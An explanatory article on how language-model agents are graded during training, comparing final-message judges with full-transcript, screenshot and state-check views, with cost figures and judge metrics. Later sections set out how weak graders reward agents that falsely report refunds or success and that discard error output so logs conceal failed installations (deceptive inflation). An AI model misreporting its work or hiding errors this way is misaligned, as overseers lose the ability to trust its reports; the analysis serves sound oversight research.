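# Grading language-model agents from their final message versus the full trajectory

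## What an agent run contains and what a grader can be shown

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It issues a command, a database query or a mouse click, reads the result and chooses its next step, often dozens of times. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and a score on each attempt shapes its later behaviour. The grader, which produces the score, can be a program, a person or a second language model, usually called a judge. Graders rarely see everything. A developer may show the grader only the agent's closing message to the user, or the complete record of its steps, or pictures of the screen, or facts collected from the environment after the agent has stopped. This choice determines which failures can affect the score, and so which behaviours training strengthens.

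### One refund, from request to database

A refund is a convenient example because it has few parts. The one used here is adapted from a simulated support desk in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), built for testing judges. The order and amounts are made up.

A customer asks for a refund on an order. The agent has seven tools, which let it find a customer, look up an order, read the refund policy for an item, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and reply. Under its written procedure, it must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility before moving any money, refund exactly the authorised amount (or escalate if the customer is not eligible), and claim nothing in its reply that the tool outputs do not support.

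Say the order cost €120. On a correct run, the agent finds the customer by her email address, then fetches the order and gets back an item code and the total. It fetches the policy, which has a 30-day window and a 10% restocking fee. The eligibility check returns a yes and an authorised amount of €108. The agent refunds €108 and tells the customer that she will receive that amount, which is less than she paid because of the fee. Between calls, it may also write out its reasoning, for instance that the fee applies and a full refund would be too much.

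In Mohammadi's notation, a run is a sequence τ = (g, s₀, …, s_T₋₁, a), where g is the request, a is the final reply, and each step s_t = (h_t, c_t, o_t) holds a thought, a tool call and an observation, which is what the tool returned. The complete record is called a trajectory, transcript or trace, more or less interchangeably. The agent writes the thoughts, calls and reply, while the observations come from the environment, but only in response to calls the agent chose to make.

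The record does not include the state of the database after the run. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this final state the "outcome". For example, an agent can end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. For the refund, the outcome is an order record with €108 refunded against it. The agent's reply does not change that order record. The payment tool in Mohammadi's environment does not enforce the procedure. It will refund an order whose eligibility nobody has checked, as he expects a real payments system would.

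The run can go wrong in ways that leave different traces. The agent might skip the eligibility check, calculate the €108 on its own from the policy, and send the customer the same reply. It might refund the full €120 while telling her €108. The refund call might return an error and the agent might report a refund anyway, which is a false success. Or the agent might handle the refund correctly but tell her that a courier will collect the item tomorrow, which no tool output mentioned.

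### From a score to a change in behaviour

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the developer samples several runs of the same task, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each run's score. A positive difference makes the text of that run more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less probable (*CoRPO*, 2025). Four attempts at the refund with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 have an average of 0.75, so three runs get a push of +0.25 and the last gets a push of −0.75. If one of the three 1s went to a run that falsely claimed success, training reinforces that false claim as strongly as it reinforces each real refund.

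That single number applies to everything the agent wrote in the run. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical arrangement: a reward of zero at every intermediate point and one reward at the end. For agents, tool outputs stay in the model's input but are left out of the training signal, since the agent did not write them (*GEAR*, 2026). The method is crude because a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it, as Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. Zhang reports that these runs span 10 to 100 or more turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

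Developers accept this mostly because the end of a task is easier to check than its middle. Anyone can check whether the customer got €108, but it is much harder to say how much credit the agent deserves for reading the policy before it checked eligibility. Replaying the run with that one step changed may be impossible if the environment cannot return to its earlier state. Over many runs the errors in credit partly cancel, because correct lookups also appear in successful runs, unless the grader makes the same mistake every time.

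### Four views of the same run

The part of a run that a grader sees, or the evidence about the run that it receives, is its view.

The narrowest common view is the final message, normally together with the user's request. It is short, so grading it takes little compute. In the refund example, it is enough to tell whether the reply answers the question and makes sense. The judge could easily spot an agent that gave up halfway and promised to get back to the customer. But runs with the skipped check, the €120 refund or the false success can all end with the same reply as the correct run. The judge then sees identical input, so even a better judge could not tell them apart. The sentence about the courier is a slightly different problem, because the judge can read it but has nothing to check it against.

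A text transcript shows all four faults, at least in principle. There is no eligibility call before the refund; the refund call uses 120 after an observation authorised 108; the error message precedes the cheerful reply; and no observation mentions a courier. The judge still has to notice these things, including the missing eligibility call. A grader can also be shown only part of the transcript. In *ParaAgent* (2026), for example, the judge that supplies part of the training reward sees the user's task, the tool results and the final answer. That would be enough to catch the unsupported claim about a courier without the judge reading the agent's own account of what it was doing.

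Even a full transcript shows the effects of an agent's actions only as the tools reported them. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists workspace files, database records, the state of a graphical interface and live web pages among the things a text record may omit. If the refund tool returns "ok" and the payment provider rejects the transfer an hour later, the transcript still looks like that of a successful run. Of the four views, though, the full transcript comes closest to information parity, where the grader has access to everything relevant that the agent saw and did.

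Screenshots matter when the agent works through a graphical interface; an agent that uses only programmatic tools produces none. Suppose the agent handles the same refund by clicking through the shop's administration page. The text record may then contain little more than a series of clicks at screen coordinates, while the images show the order page, the amount typed into a box, and a green banner confirming the refund. A judge given all the images sees roughly what was on the agent's screen, but not what was further down the page or what happened between two images. A judge given only the last image cannot tell whether the agent ever opened the eligibility page. The banner also doesn't prove that the refund went through. Anthropic makes this point about WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, whose graders check the backend to confirm that an order exists instead of relying on the confirmation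 page.

Independent evidence is whatever the grader obtains from the environment without going through the agent. Its simplest form is a state check, a program that inspects the database or files after the run. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, use one to grade simulated customer service, including returns to an online shop. Their program gives a score of 0 or 1 for whether the final database matches the single correct one exactly, and another for whether the agent's messages contain the required information, then multiplies the two. Such a check would catch the €120 refund and the false success. It would miss the skipped eligibility check, because the database ends up the same, and the courier, because the message still contains the right figure. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn the full reward after issuing a return without the customer confirmation that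 the shop's policy requires. The check also requires each task to be written so that only one final state is correct.

A judge can also find evidence itself. A survey by You et al. covers judges with their own tools, which can reopen a file, query a database or rerun code before giving a verdict. In the refund example, such a judge could look up the order and find the rejected transfer.

### What a judge sees and what its instructions ask

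You et al. represent a judge with no tools as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being judged, C is the accompanying material, such as a scoring rubric or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. A developer can change x and the instructions independently. For example, the prompt that *AJ-Bench* (2026) gives to a transcript judge has one slot for the trajectory and another for the evaluation guidelines.

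In practice they tend to change together. Mohammadi's final-message judge has instructions to report a fault only when the answer itself gives a reason to, and not to treat unseen steps as evidence of failure. His transcript judge has instructions to go through the steps in order, and to count a right answer reached the wrong way as a failure. If the transcript judge does better, a reader cannot tell whether the extra text helped or the stricter question did. Crossing the two choices gives four judges, which are in quite different positions when the agent has skipped the eligibility check:

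| | Asked whether the reply resolves the request | Asked to check each step against the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the request and reply | Finds nothing wrong, since the reply is correct | Has no steps to check, and must guess or decline to answer |
| Sees the full transcript | Has the omission in front of it, but the question does not concern it | Can find that the refund came without a check |

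The top right cell is a reason to let a judge return "Unknown" when it lacks the information for a verdict, as Anthropic recommends.

A grader that sees the full trajectory also doesn't have to grade the agent's steps. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not expect, and it often prefers to grade what the agent produced. Its example of a refund task grades both results and steps. A rubric covers empathy and clarity, a state check covers whether the refund went through, and a check on the tool calls covers whether the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less. A developer who adopts the tool-call check has decided that verifying identity is part of the job, so skipping it is a failure even when the customer turns out to be genuine.

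### Measuring whether a judge is right

To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with labels that they trust more, from careful human review or from a reliable state check. Take 100 refund runs, of which 60 really succeeded, and a judge that passes or fails each one:

| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 54 | 6 |
| Run failed | 10 | 30 |

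Precision is the share of passed runs that succeeded, here 54 of 64, or 84%. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed, 54 of 60, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passed, 10 of 40, or 25%. This rate is especially important in training, because each false positive rewards the agent for failing.

Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. On 100 runs of a harder task where the agent succeeds only 20 times, the same judge, with its 90% recall and 25% false-positive rate, passes 18 good runs and 20 bad ones. Its precision falls to 47%.

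When the purpose is to detect faults, researchers usually treat the faulty run, not the good one, as the "positive" class, as Mohammadi does. Recall then means the share of faulty runs that the judge flags (30 of 40 in the table, or 75%), and a false positive is an alarm on a good run (6 of 60, or 10%). "False alarm" is a clearer name for this error.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The judge and the labels agree on 84 of 100 runs, but a judge that passed runs at random would also agree with the labels fairly often. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the general formula as κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's version calculates p_e as if the judge's verdicts and the labels were each assigned at random, at their own overall pass rates. The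 judge passes 64% of runs and 60% are labelled as passes, so p_e = 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.528, and κ = (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) ≈ 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed every run would agree with the labels 60% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

A widely used scale by Landis and Koch labels kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a surgical paper that applies the scale, notes that the categories are arbitrary. Kappa also varies with the success rate. On the harder task, for example, the same judge's kappa is about 0.49.

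Some judges return a score instead of a verdict, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a run passes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises such a judge across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. If three successful runs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two failed runs score 0.6 and 0.2, the successful run scores higher in five of the six pairings of a successful run with a failed one, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5. AUROC doesn't measure how the judge performs at the threshold in use. In this example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 excludes the failed run that scored 0.6, and the same two successful runs still pass.

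Mohammadi adds a measure called paired discrimination for cases in which researchers have planted the faults themselves. Suppose they introduce one fault into each of 50 correct runs, and a judge flags 30 of the faulty versions and 25 of the originals. Recall on faults is 60%, and the false-positive rate is 50%. Paired discrimination is the difference between the two rates, here 10 percentage points. It estimates how much of the flagging is a response to the faults, and its expected value is zero for any fault the judge isn't shown.

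## Why final-message grading is cheap and common

A judge that reads only an agent's final message misses any fault that isn't evident in it. Developers still use such judges, and cost is the easiest of their reasons to quantify.

### The price of one grade

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, most of them tool output. A judge grading the full transcript reads 402,000 tokens, including 2,000 for the task and rubric. A judge grading only a 1,000-token final message, with the same task and rubric, reads 3,000. At an assumed input price of $2 per million tokens, grading the transcript costs about $0.80 per run and grading the message costs $0.006. For 100,000 runs, that is about $80,400 and $600.

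A training project can quickly reach almost 100,000 runs. *Agent-R²* (2026), which trains a small model to produce work documents, sets aside 1,000 tasks for reinforcement learning. Eight attempts at each task in each of 12 passes would make 96,000 runs.

These calculations leave out the judge's output, which varies a lot in length. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) had several models look for errors in about 1,000 transcripts. With the simplest method, GPT-5.4 wrote about 76 tokens per transcript and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3,100. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, 3,000 tokens of reasoning would add $0.03 to the cost of grading either the message or the transcript. Grading the transcript would then cost about 23 times as much as grading the message, instead of 134 times.

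The length of the run matters more. The 400,000-token example is near the top of Zhang's range of 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, and several published collections contain much shorter runs. *SoFT* (2026) uses a training set of customer-service, coding and other agent runs, which average about 6,000 tokens with the agents' reasoning removed and are capped at 32,768. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that most runs of agents working at a command line fit within 32,768 tokens, though a sizeable minority do not. Runs on research tasks are longer. The 1,170 runs in *IdeaTrail* (2026), in which agents develop scientific ideas, average about 79,000 tokens of message text, and the longest full record has 255,865. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), developers generated search runs with target lengths of up to 512,000 tokens.

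The table applies the same assumed price to these lengths, again with 2,000 tokens for the task and rubric.

| Run | Tokens in the record | One full-transcript grade | 100,000 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run in *SoFT* | 6,000 | $0.016 | $1,600 |
| Average run in *IdeaTrail*, message text only | 79,000 | $0.16 | $16,200 |
| Longest run in *IdeaTrail*, full record | 256,000 | $0.52 | $51,600 |
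| The 200-step example | 400,000 | $0.80 | $80,400 |
| Longest target in *K2-Horizon* | 512,000 | $1.03 | $102,800 |

Grading a 1,000-token closing message costs $600 per 100,000 runs in every row. For the shortest runs, grading the full transcript costs less than three times as much, so price is a poor reason to leave it out. These collections may understate the length of runs in reinforcement learning, because developers filter and truncate the data they train on. Runs through a graphical interface also produce screenshots, which make the record larger.

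### Compared with the cost of the run itself

The developer has also paid to produce the run, which usually costs far more than reading it once. An agent calls its model at every step, and each call normally includes the whole history so far. Over the 200 steps, the model takes in 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 199) = 39.8 million tokens, about 100 times the length of the transcript.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured agents' token use on 500 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with eight models and four attempts per task. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and input tokens accounted for most of the cost.

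Prompt caching reduces this bill. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges much less for that text when a later call begins with it. This helps agents because each call repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end. Even so, Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, although an output token cost roughly 80 times as much as a cached one.

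If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, the agent in the 200-step example rereads 39.4 million tokens at $0.20 per million and takes in 0.4 million new ones at $2 per million, for a total of about $8.70 before any output. A judge that reads the transcript once gets no discount, since no earlier call contained that prompt, and adds $0.80. Grading the final message adds less than 0.1% to the cost of the run. Grading the transcript therefore costs 134 times as much as grading the final message, but it raises the price of a graded run by only about 9%. Without caching, the run would cost about $80 and the transcript grade would add only 1%.

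This comparison assumes that the agent and the judge cost the same per token, which often isn't true in training. The agent in *Agent-R²* is a cheap model with 4 billion parameters, while its judge is Qwen3.6-Plus, a newer model from the same family. When the judge costs much more per token than the agent, grading can be the larger expense. Developers can also pair an expensive agent with a cheaper judge. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol runs the agents that build software tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash makes the judgments that need only one call.

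Cost also depends on the number of judge calls per run. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of a rubric. Ten judges that each read the 402,000-token prompt would cost $8.04, nearly as much as the run. Caching helps here if the transcript comes first in the prompt and the criterion last, because only the first call is billed at full price for the transcript. With caching, the ten calls would cost about $1.53, ignoring any surcharge for storing the text. Ten grades of the final message would cost $0.06 even without caching.

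Cutting long tool outputs from the transcript saves money when the judge has no tools to reread them, but the judge loses any evidence in the removed text. For agents, the same cut can raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' token spending, cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8% because the agent spent extra turns rereading what was missing.

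The cost of grading transcripts is also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that one run of a task could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task, though the most expensive of four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The eight models generally used more tokens on tasks they all failed than on tasks they all solved, so a developer who grades whole transcripts spends disproportionately on long, unsuccessful runs. When the researchers asked the models to predict their own token use, the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39. The cost of grading final messages depends much less on how the run went.

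### Context limits and speed

A judge model cannot read a transcript in one pass if the transcript exceeds its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. In *IdeaTrail*, 29.7% of the full records exceed 128,000 tokens. Agents work under similar limits. *TrajLong* (2026) allows its agents 131,072 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 229,376 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

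The full record can be longer than the agent's context window. In *K2-Horizon*, the model receives the system prompt, the first user message and only the most recent messages, up to 100,000 tokens at each step, while the software records everything. If the record reaches 512,000 tokens, the model never has more than a fifth of it in view at once. A judge with the same window would need to read the record in pieces or work from a summary.

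Larger context windows have made long inputs less of a problem. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, some agents have windows of 1,000,000 tokens, with software that condenses the history at 500,000, and others have windows of 272,000. The 402,000-token prompt would fit in the larger window but not the smaller one. Limited context was a strong argument for short inputs when most models had 128,000-token windows. That argument now applies mainly to the longest runs and to developers who want a small, cheap judge.

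*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports how long grading takes. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took an average of 17 seconds to fill in a 24-item checklist for a stretch of coding-agent work, which the researchers judged too slow and expensive for large-scale use. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the same labels, which took 1.1 seconds. They timed only ten stretches, but a 16-fold gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Both models read the agent's steps, so the speedup came from using a smaller model rather than from reading less of the trajectory. The smaller model reproduced o3's labels imperfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.78 across the checklist.

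Reading speed is probably not the main bottleneck in training, since a developer can grade many runs in parallel. At 17 seconds each, 100,000 grades take 472 hours in sequence but under five hours with 100 running at once. Judges that use tools are slower because they must wait for each tool call to finish. *Agent-R²* rejected such a judge as inefficient for reinforcement learning and instead used a single model call that compares the agent's files with a rubric and reference files. Tools also increase how much a judge reads. In the error-finding experiment, GPT-5.4 used about 6,000 tokens per transcript with the simplest method and about 18,600 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

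### One rubric, many routes

Part of the appeal of final-message grading is that a developer can write one rubric, asking whether the reply answers the request fully and clearly, and use it on thousands of tasks. This works because requests and replies look much the same whether the agent was handling a refund, fixing a bug or researching a market. A state check is cheaper to run than any judge, but someone has to write one for each task and build an environment whose final state a program can inspect.

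A rubric for the agent's steps can be general too, as the 24-item checklist shows, but the same step can be linked to failure in one setting and not in another. Wang and colleagues compared success rates with and without each behaviour on their list. On SWE-bench, runs in which the agent skipped reasonable testing succeeded 21 percentage points less often. In real use, where success meant roughly that users kept the agent's code, the difference was 1 point and not statistically significant. Runs in which the agent repeated a failed action succeeded 20 points less often on SWE-bench but 6 points more often in real use. The researchers attribute the weaker pattern in real use to noisier measures of success, which is plausible because users discard good code for many reasons. Still, a developer who applied step penalties from the benchmark to real users' requests would be relying on relationships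 that barely show up in real use.

Anthropic does not require a fixed sequence of tool calls because an agent can take many valid routes, which is also a reason to grade results rather than steps. *Agent-R²* raises a related concern about training. It rewards only the result and does not penalise failed tool calls, to avoid teaching the agent to prefer particular tools. Anthropic describes a similar effect with web search, where a team that tests only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

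Grading only the result can still be too strict. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the simulated customer a better solution than the designers had planned, and the benchmark marked the run as a failure. In another, the model scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed several faults of this kind and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic's engineers find such errors by reading transcripts, and they advise other teams to do the same, even when the score depends only on the result. A team can read transcripts for a sample of runs, which takes much less work than grading every transcript.

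Anthropic's advice to grade what the agent produced supports final-message grading for some tasks but not others. Following that advice for a refund means checking the payment system. But if the user asked for a research report, the final message may be the report itself, so a judge that reads it sees the whole product.

Final-message grading is easiest to defend for reports, essays and other written answers, where no database holds the result. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and it recommends using rubrics and checking them often against expert opinion. It also recommends checking that the sources the agent retrieved support the report's claims, which requires giving the judge those sources or some substitute. Reports can also take many tokens to grade. A judge that reads a 10,000-token report separately for each of 20 criteria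 processes over 200,000 tokens without caching, about two and a half times as many as in one reading of the message text of an average *IdeaTrail* run.

### What judges receive in published training recipes

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in what the judge sees, largely because the tasks differ. The clearest examples of grading the final text come from deep-research agents, which search for sources and write a long answer. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses a judge model to score the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each rubric item. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which gives the judge the question, the finished report and one criterion, and asks for a score from 0 to 4. For factual criteria, the prompt also includes supporting evidence, so the judge can check a fact without seeing the agent's searches.

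When an agent produces a file or a piece of software, the judge receives that product. In *Agent-R²*, for example, the judge gets the agent's files. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewarding software work based on test results and checks that earlier functions still work, with a judge as an additional check on the submitted code change. The developers also discard unfinished and invalid runs before training, so what happens during a run can decide whether it is used for training, even though the reward is based on the outcome.

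Other developers show the judge the agent's steps. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) covers long tasks with many tools and no simple test of success. Its judge scores the whole trajectory using a fixed rubric for the task, and the reward gives most weight to whether the agent fulfilled the request. The paper argues that this method is cost-efficient because specific criteria make the judge's work easier. In *ARISE-RL* (2026), the judge also scores the trajectory against a list of criteria, and it has its own tools for travel planning. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) scores individual turns, for example on whether a tool call was accurate and added useful information. It limits this training to fairly easy tasks with short runs, and reports that this made training more stable and produced larger gains for a 3-billion-parameter model. Short runs also make turn-by-turn grading cheaper.

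Partial views, such as the one the ParaAgent judge receives, also save tokens. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its judge one successful run in full and only short indexes of the failed attempts at the same task, with tools for opening parts of those attempts. The judge then picks a short segment of the successful run to receive credit in addition to the reward for the result.

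None of these nine recipes bases the reward only on a closing message about work that the judge cannot see. Where the judge reads only the final text, that text is the work being graded. In the other recipes, the judge has files, test results or at least some of the agent's steps. Nine recipes are too few to show how common each arrangement is, and developers who rely on a weak reward may be less inclined to publish it.

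The descriptions also vary in detail. *DEEPRUBRIC*, *ARISE-RL* and the paper on pivotal decisions include their judges' prompts, so a reader can check exactly what the judges were given. A phrase such as "outcome-based reward" describes what earns the score but not what the grader saw, since a grader could judge the outcome from a message, a transcript or a database. Anthropic's guide covers evaluation and does not disclose what graders see when the company trains Claude.

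## What happens in theory when the agent knows more than its grader

If a judge reads only the final message, a refund agent can earn the same score for reporting a refund as for making one. Whether training then favours false reports depends on how the judge treats claims it cannot check. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically for human evaluators, and most of the model carries over to a judge that is a language model.

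### Feedback based on what the evaluator believes

The model concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs, a learning system infers each run's value from their choices, and the agent trains to produce runs with high inferred value. Earlier theory assumed that the people saw everything that happened in each run. In that case, enough comparisons reveal every run's value up to an added constant that does not change which behaviour is best.

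Lang and colleagues instead suppose that the agent sees everything and the evaluator sees only part of it. In their notation, s is the whole sequence of states that the environment passes through during a run (in Mohammadi's, s_t was one of the agent's steps). Every state has a reward, and the true return G(s) is the sum of these rewards, with later ones possibly counting for less. The evaluator sees O(s), for example a log file. Several runs may produce the same log, so the evaluator holds a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which assigns a probability to each run s′ that could lie behind it. The observed return is the average true return under that belief:

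G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all runs s′

Two runs that look identical to the evaluator therefore have the same observed return, however different their true returns are.

The evaluator usually, but not always, prefers the run with the higher observed return. The probability of choosing run s over run s′ is σ(β × (G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′))), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and β sets how consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking run. Lang and colleagues regard this as a generous assumption about real people. A learning system that wrongly assumes the evaluator saw everything will infer G_obs and treat it as the true return G. Training therefore maximises J_obs, the agent's average observed return, although the developer wants to maximise J, its average true return.

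### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can score a run too high or too low. The overestimation error is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Their averages over all the runs an agent produces are Ē⁺ and Ē⁻. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures of a policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Both definitions compare the policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one.

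| | Evaluator's error, relative to the reference | Return, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inflation | Average overestimation (Ē⁺) is higher | Observed return (J_obs) is higher |
| Overjustification | Average underestimation (Ē⁻) is lower | True return (J) is lower |

An agent that overjustifies gives up real value to show the evaluator what it did. The paper compares it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. This leaves the advisor better informed but makes the meeting less useful, because there is no time to discuss what to do next.

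Neither definition requires intent. An agent can inflate its results in this sense without representing what the evaluator believes, because training selects for whatever behavior scores well.

Theorem 4.5 connects the definitions to training. It assumes that observations are deterministic, so a given state always looks the same to the evaluator. If one policy maximizes true return but not observed return, and another maximizes observed return but not true return, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

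The proof uses the identity E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, which holds for every run, so on average Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy that is best, so its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be higher. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification.

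The theorem has no consequences when the policy that looks best is also the best one. It also doesn't determine how large the errors will be. It describes the end point of training with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which real projects do not reach.

### An installation error that the user never sees

The paper's main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics cards. The evaluator reads a log of the agent's commands. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with an addition to the command that discards error messages.

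The true return is 1 if the agent installs only the drivers and 11 if it also installs CUDA successfully. If the CUDA installation fails, the return is −4 when the log shows the error and −4 − r when it does not, where r measures how much the user minds the concealment. A successful installation prints the same confirmation whether or not the agent discards errors. But if the installation fails and the agent has discarded the error, the log shows only the drivers, as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

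Suppose r is 1 and CUDA installs successfully half the time. An evaluator who sees a log with no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure, and so values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. This is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return J | Observed return J_obs | Overestimation Ē⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 0 |
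| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Normal logging is best for the user, but RLHF would train the agent to discard errors, which is deceptive inflation. In general, RLHF favours discarding errors whenever the evaluator's suspicion on seeing the resulting log is below 5/(5 + r), which is about 83% here. Lang and colleagues trained agents with a simulated evaluator across a range of penalties and levels of suspicion, and the agents switched from one behaviour to the other exactly where the formula predicted.

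Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always help. If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values the resulting log at −4.4. An agent that tries CUDA with normal logging averages −2.5, so training favours overjustification, in which the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail only because the log leaves no room for suspicion. A more trusting evaluator does not fix the problem, because trying CUDA and discarding errors then always looks better than stopping. If the attempt fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped, and if it succeeds, the evaluator sees a success.

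Another example in the paper shows that no rule for choosing between logs can fix this. Two end states look the same to the evaluator, but the user wants only one of them. The best action usually reaches the wanted state but occasionally ends in a third state that looks different. Another action always reaches the unwanted look-alike. Any evaluator must score the two look-alikes equally. If they score above the third state, the action that always reaches the unwanted look-alike wins. If they score below it, an action that goes straight to the third state wins. The best action can at most tie, when all three states score the same.

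### Allowing for what the evaluator could not see

Part of the difficulty is that the learning system wrongly assumes the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask how much a system could learn about the true return if it knew the evaluator's belief B exactly. Theorem 5.2 shows that the evaluator's choices determine the true return up to an added constant and a set of functions that the paper calls the ambiguity. A function is in this set if some assignment of rewards to states produces it and its average under the evaluator's belief is zero for every possible observation. In symbols, the set is ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ converts rewards on states into returns on runs. Adding such a function to the true return changes none of the evaluator's choices, so no amount of feedback can detect it.

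The CUDA example has an ambiguity of this kind. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent would have discarded errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. The true return is 11 in both, so the average is 11. Returns of 1 for the normal command and 21 for the one that discards errors have the same average, so an evaluator with those preferences would make identical choices. With those returns, however, discarding errors has an expected return of 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8, while normal logging has an expected return of −1.5. A system that perfectly models what the evaluator can't see could therefore still learn to hide errors.

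In other environments the ambiguity disappears. In the paper's second example, an agent installs NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, with a command that prints nothing when it succeeds. Ordinary RLHF can push the agent to use verbose logging that the user doesn't want, or to skip the installation and rely on the evaluator to assume it worked. But the evaluator's choices contain enough information to recover the true return, so a system that correctly models the evaluator's beliefs learns the best policy.

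The researchers tested four configurations of these examples. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none, and the corrected version found it in three. The researchers attribute one of the three to luck, since some ambiguity remained. All four tests used a simulated evaluator whose belief the system knew in full. B would be hard to specify for people. A model judge's behaviour is easier to model, because a developer can run the judge thousands of times and measure how it responds to a given message. The ambiguity would remain, though, because it arises from what the judge cannot see.

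### A judge that sees only the claim

The same definitions apply to a judge that reads only the final message. In a simple example, completing the task is worth 1, admitting failure 0, and falsely claiming success −1. The judge believes any admission of failure and gives any claim of success a 0.8 probability of being true. Every claim of success therefore scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

| How the run ends | True return | Score | Overestimation | Underestimation |
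|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed, agent claims success | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Task failed, agent admits it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task failed, agent claims success | −1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

The false claim beats the admission, and GRPO would reinforce it as strongly as a real success.

An agent that can complete the task 70% of the time has a true return of 0.7 and an observed return of 0.42 if it admits its failures. If it always claims success, its true return falls to 0.4 and its observed return rises to 0.6. Average overestimation rises from 0 to 0.48 while underestimation stays at 0.28, so this is deceptive inflation without overjustification. The agent also has no scoring incentive to attempt the task, because an agent that does nothing and claims success scores 0.6 every time, the same as one that works hard first.

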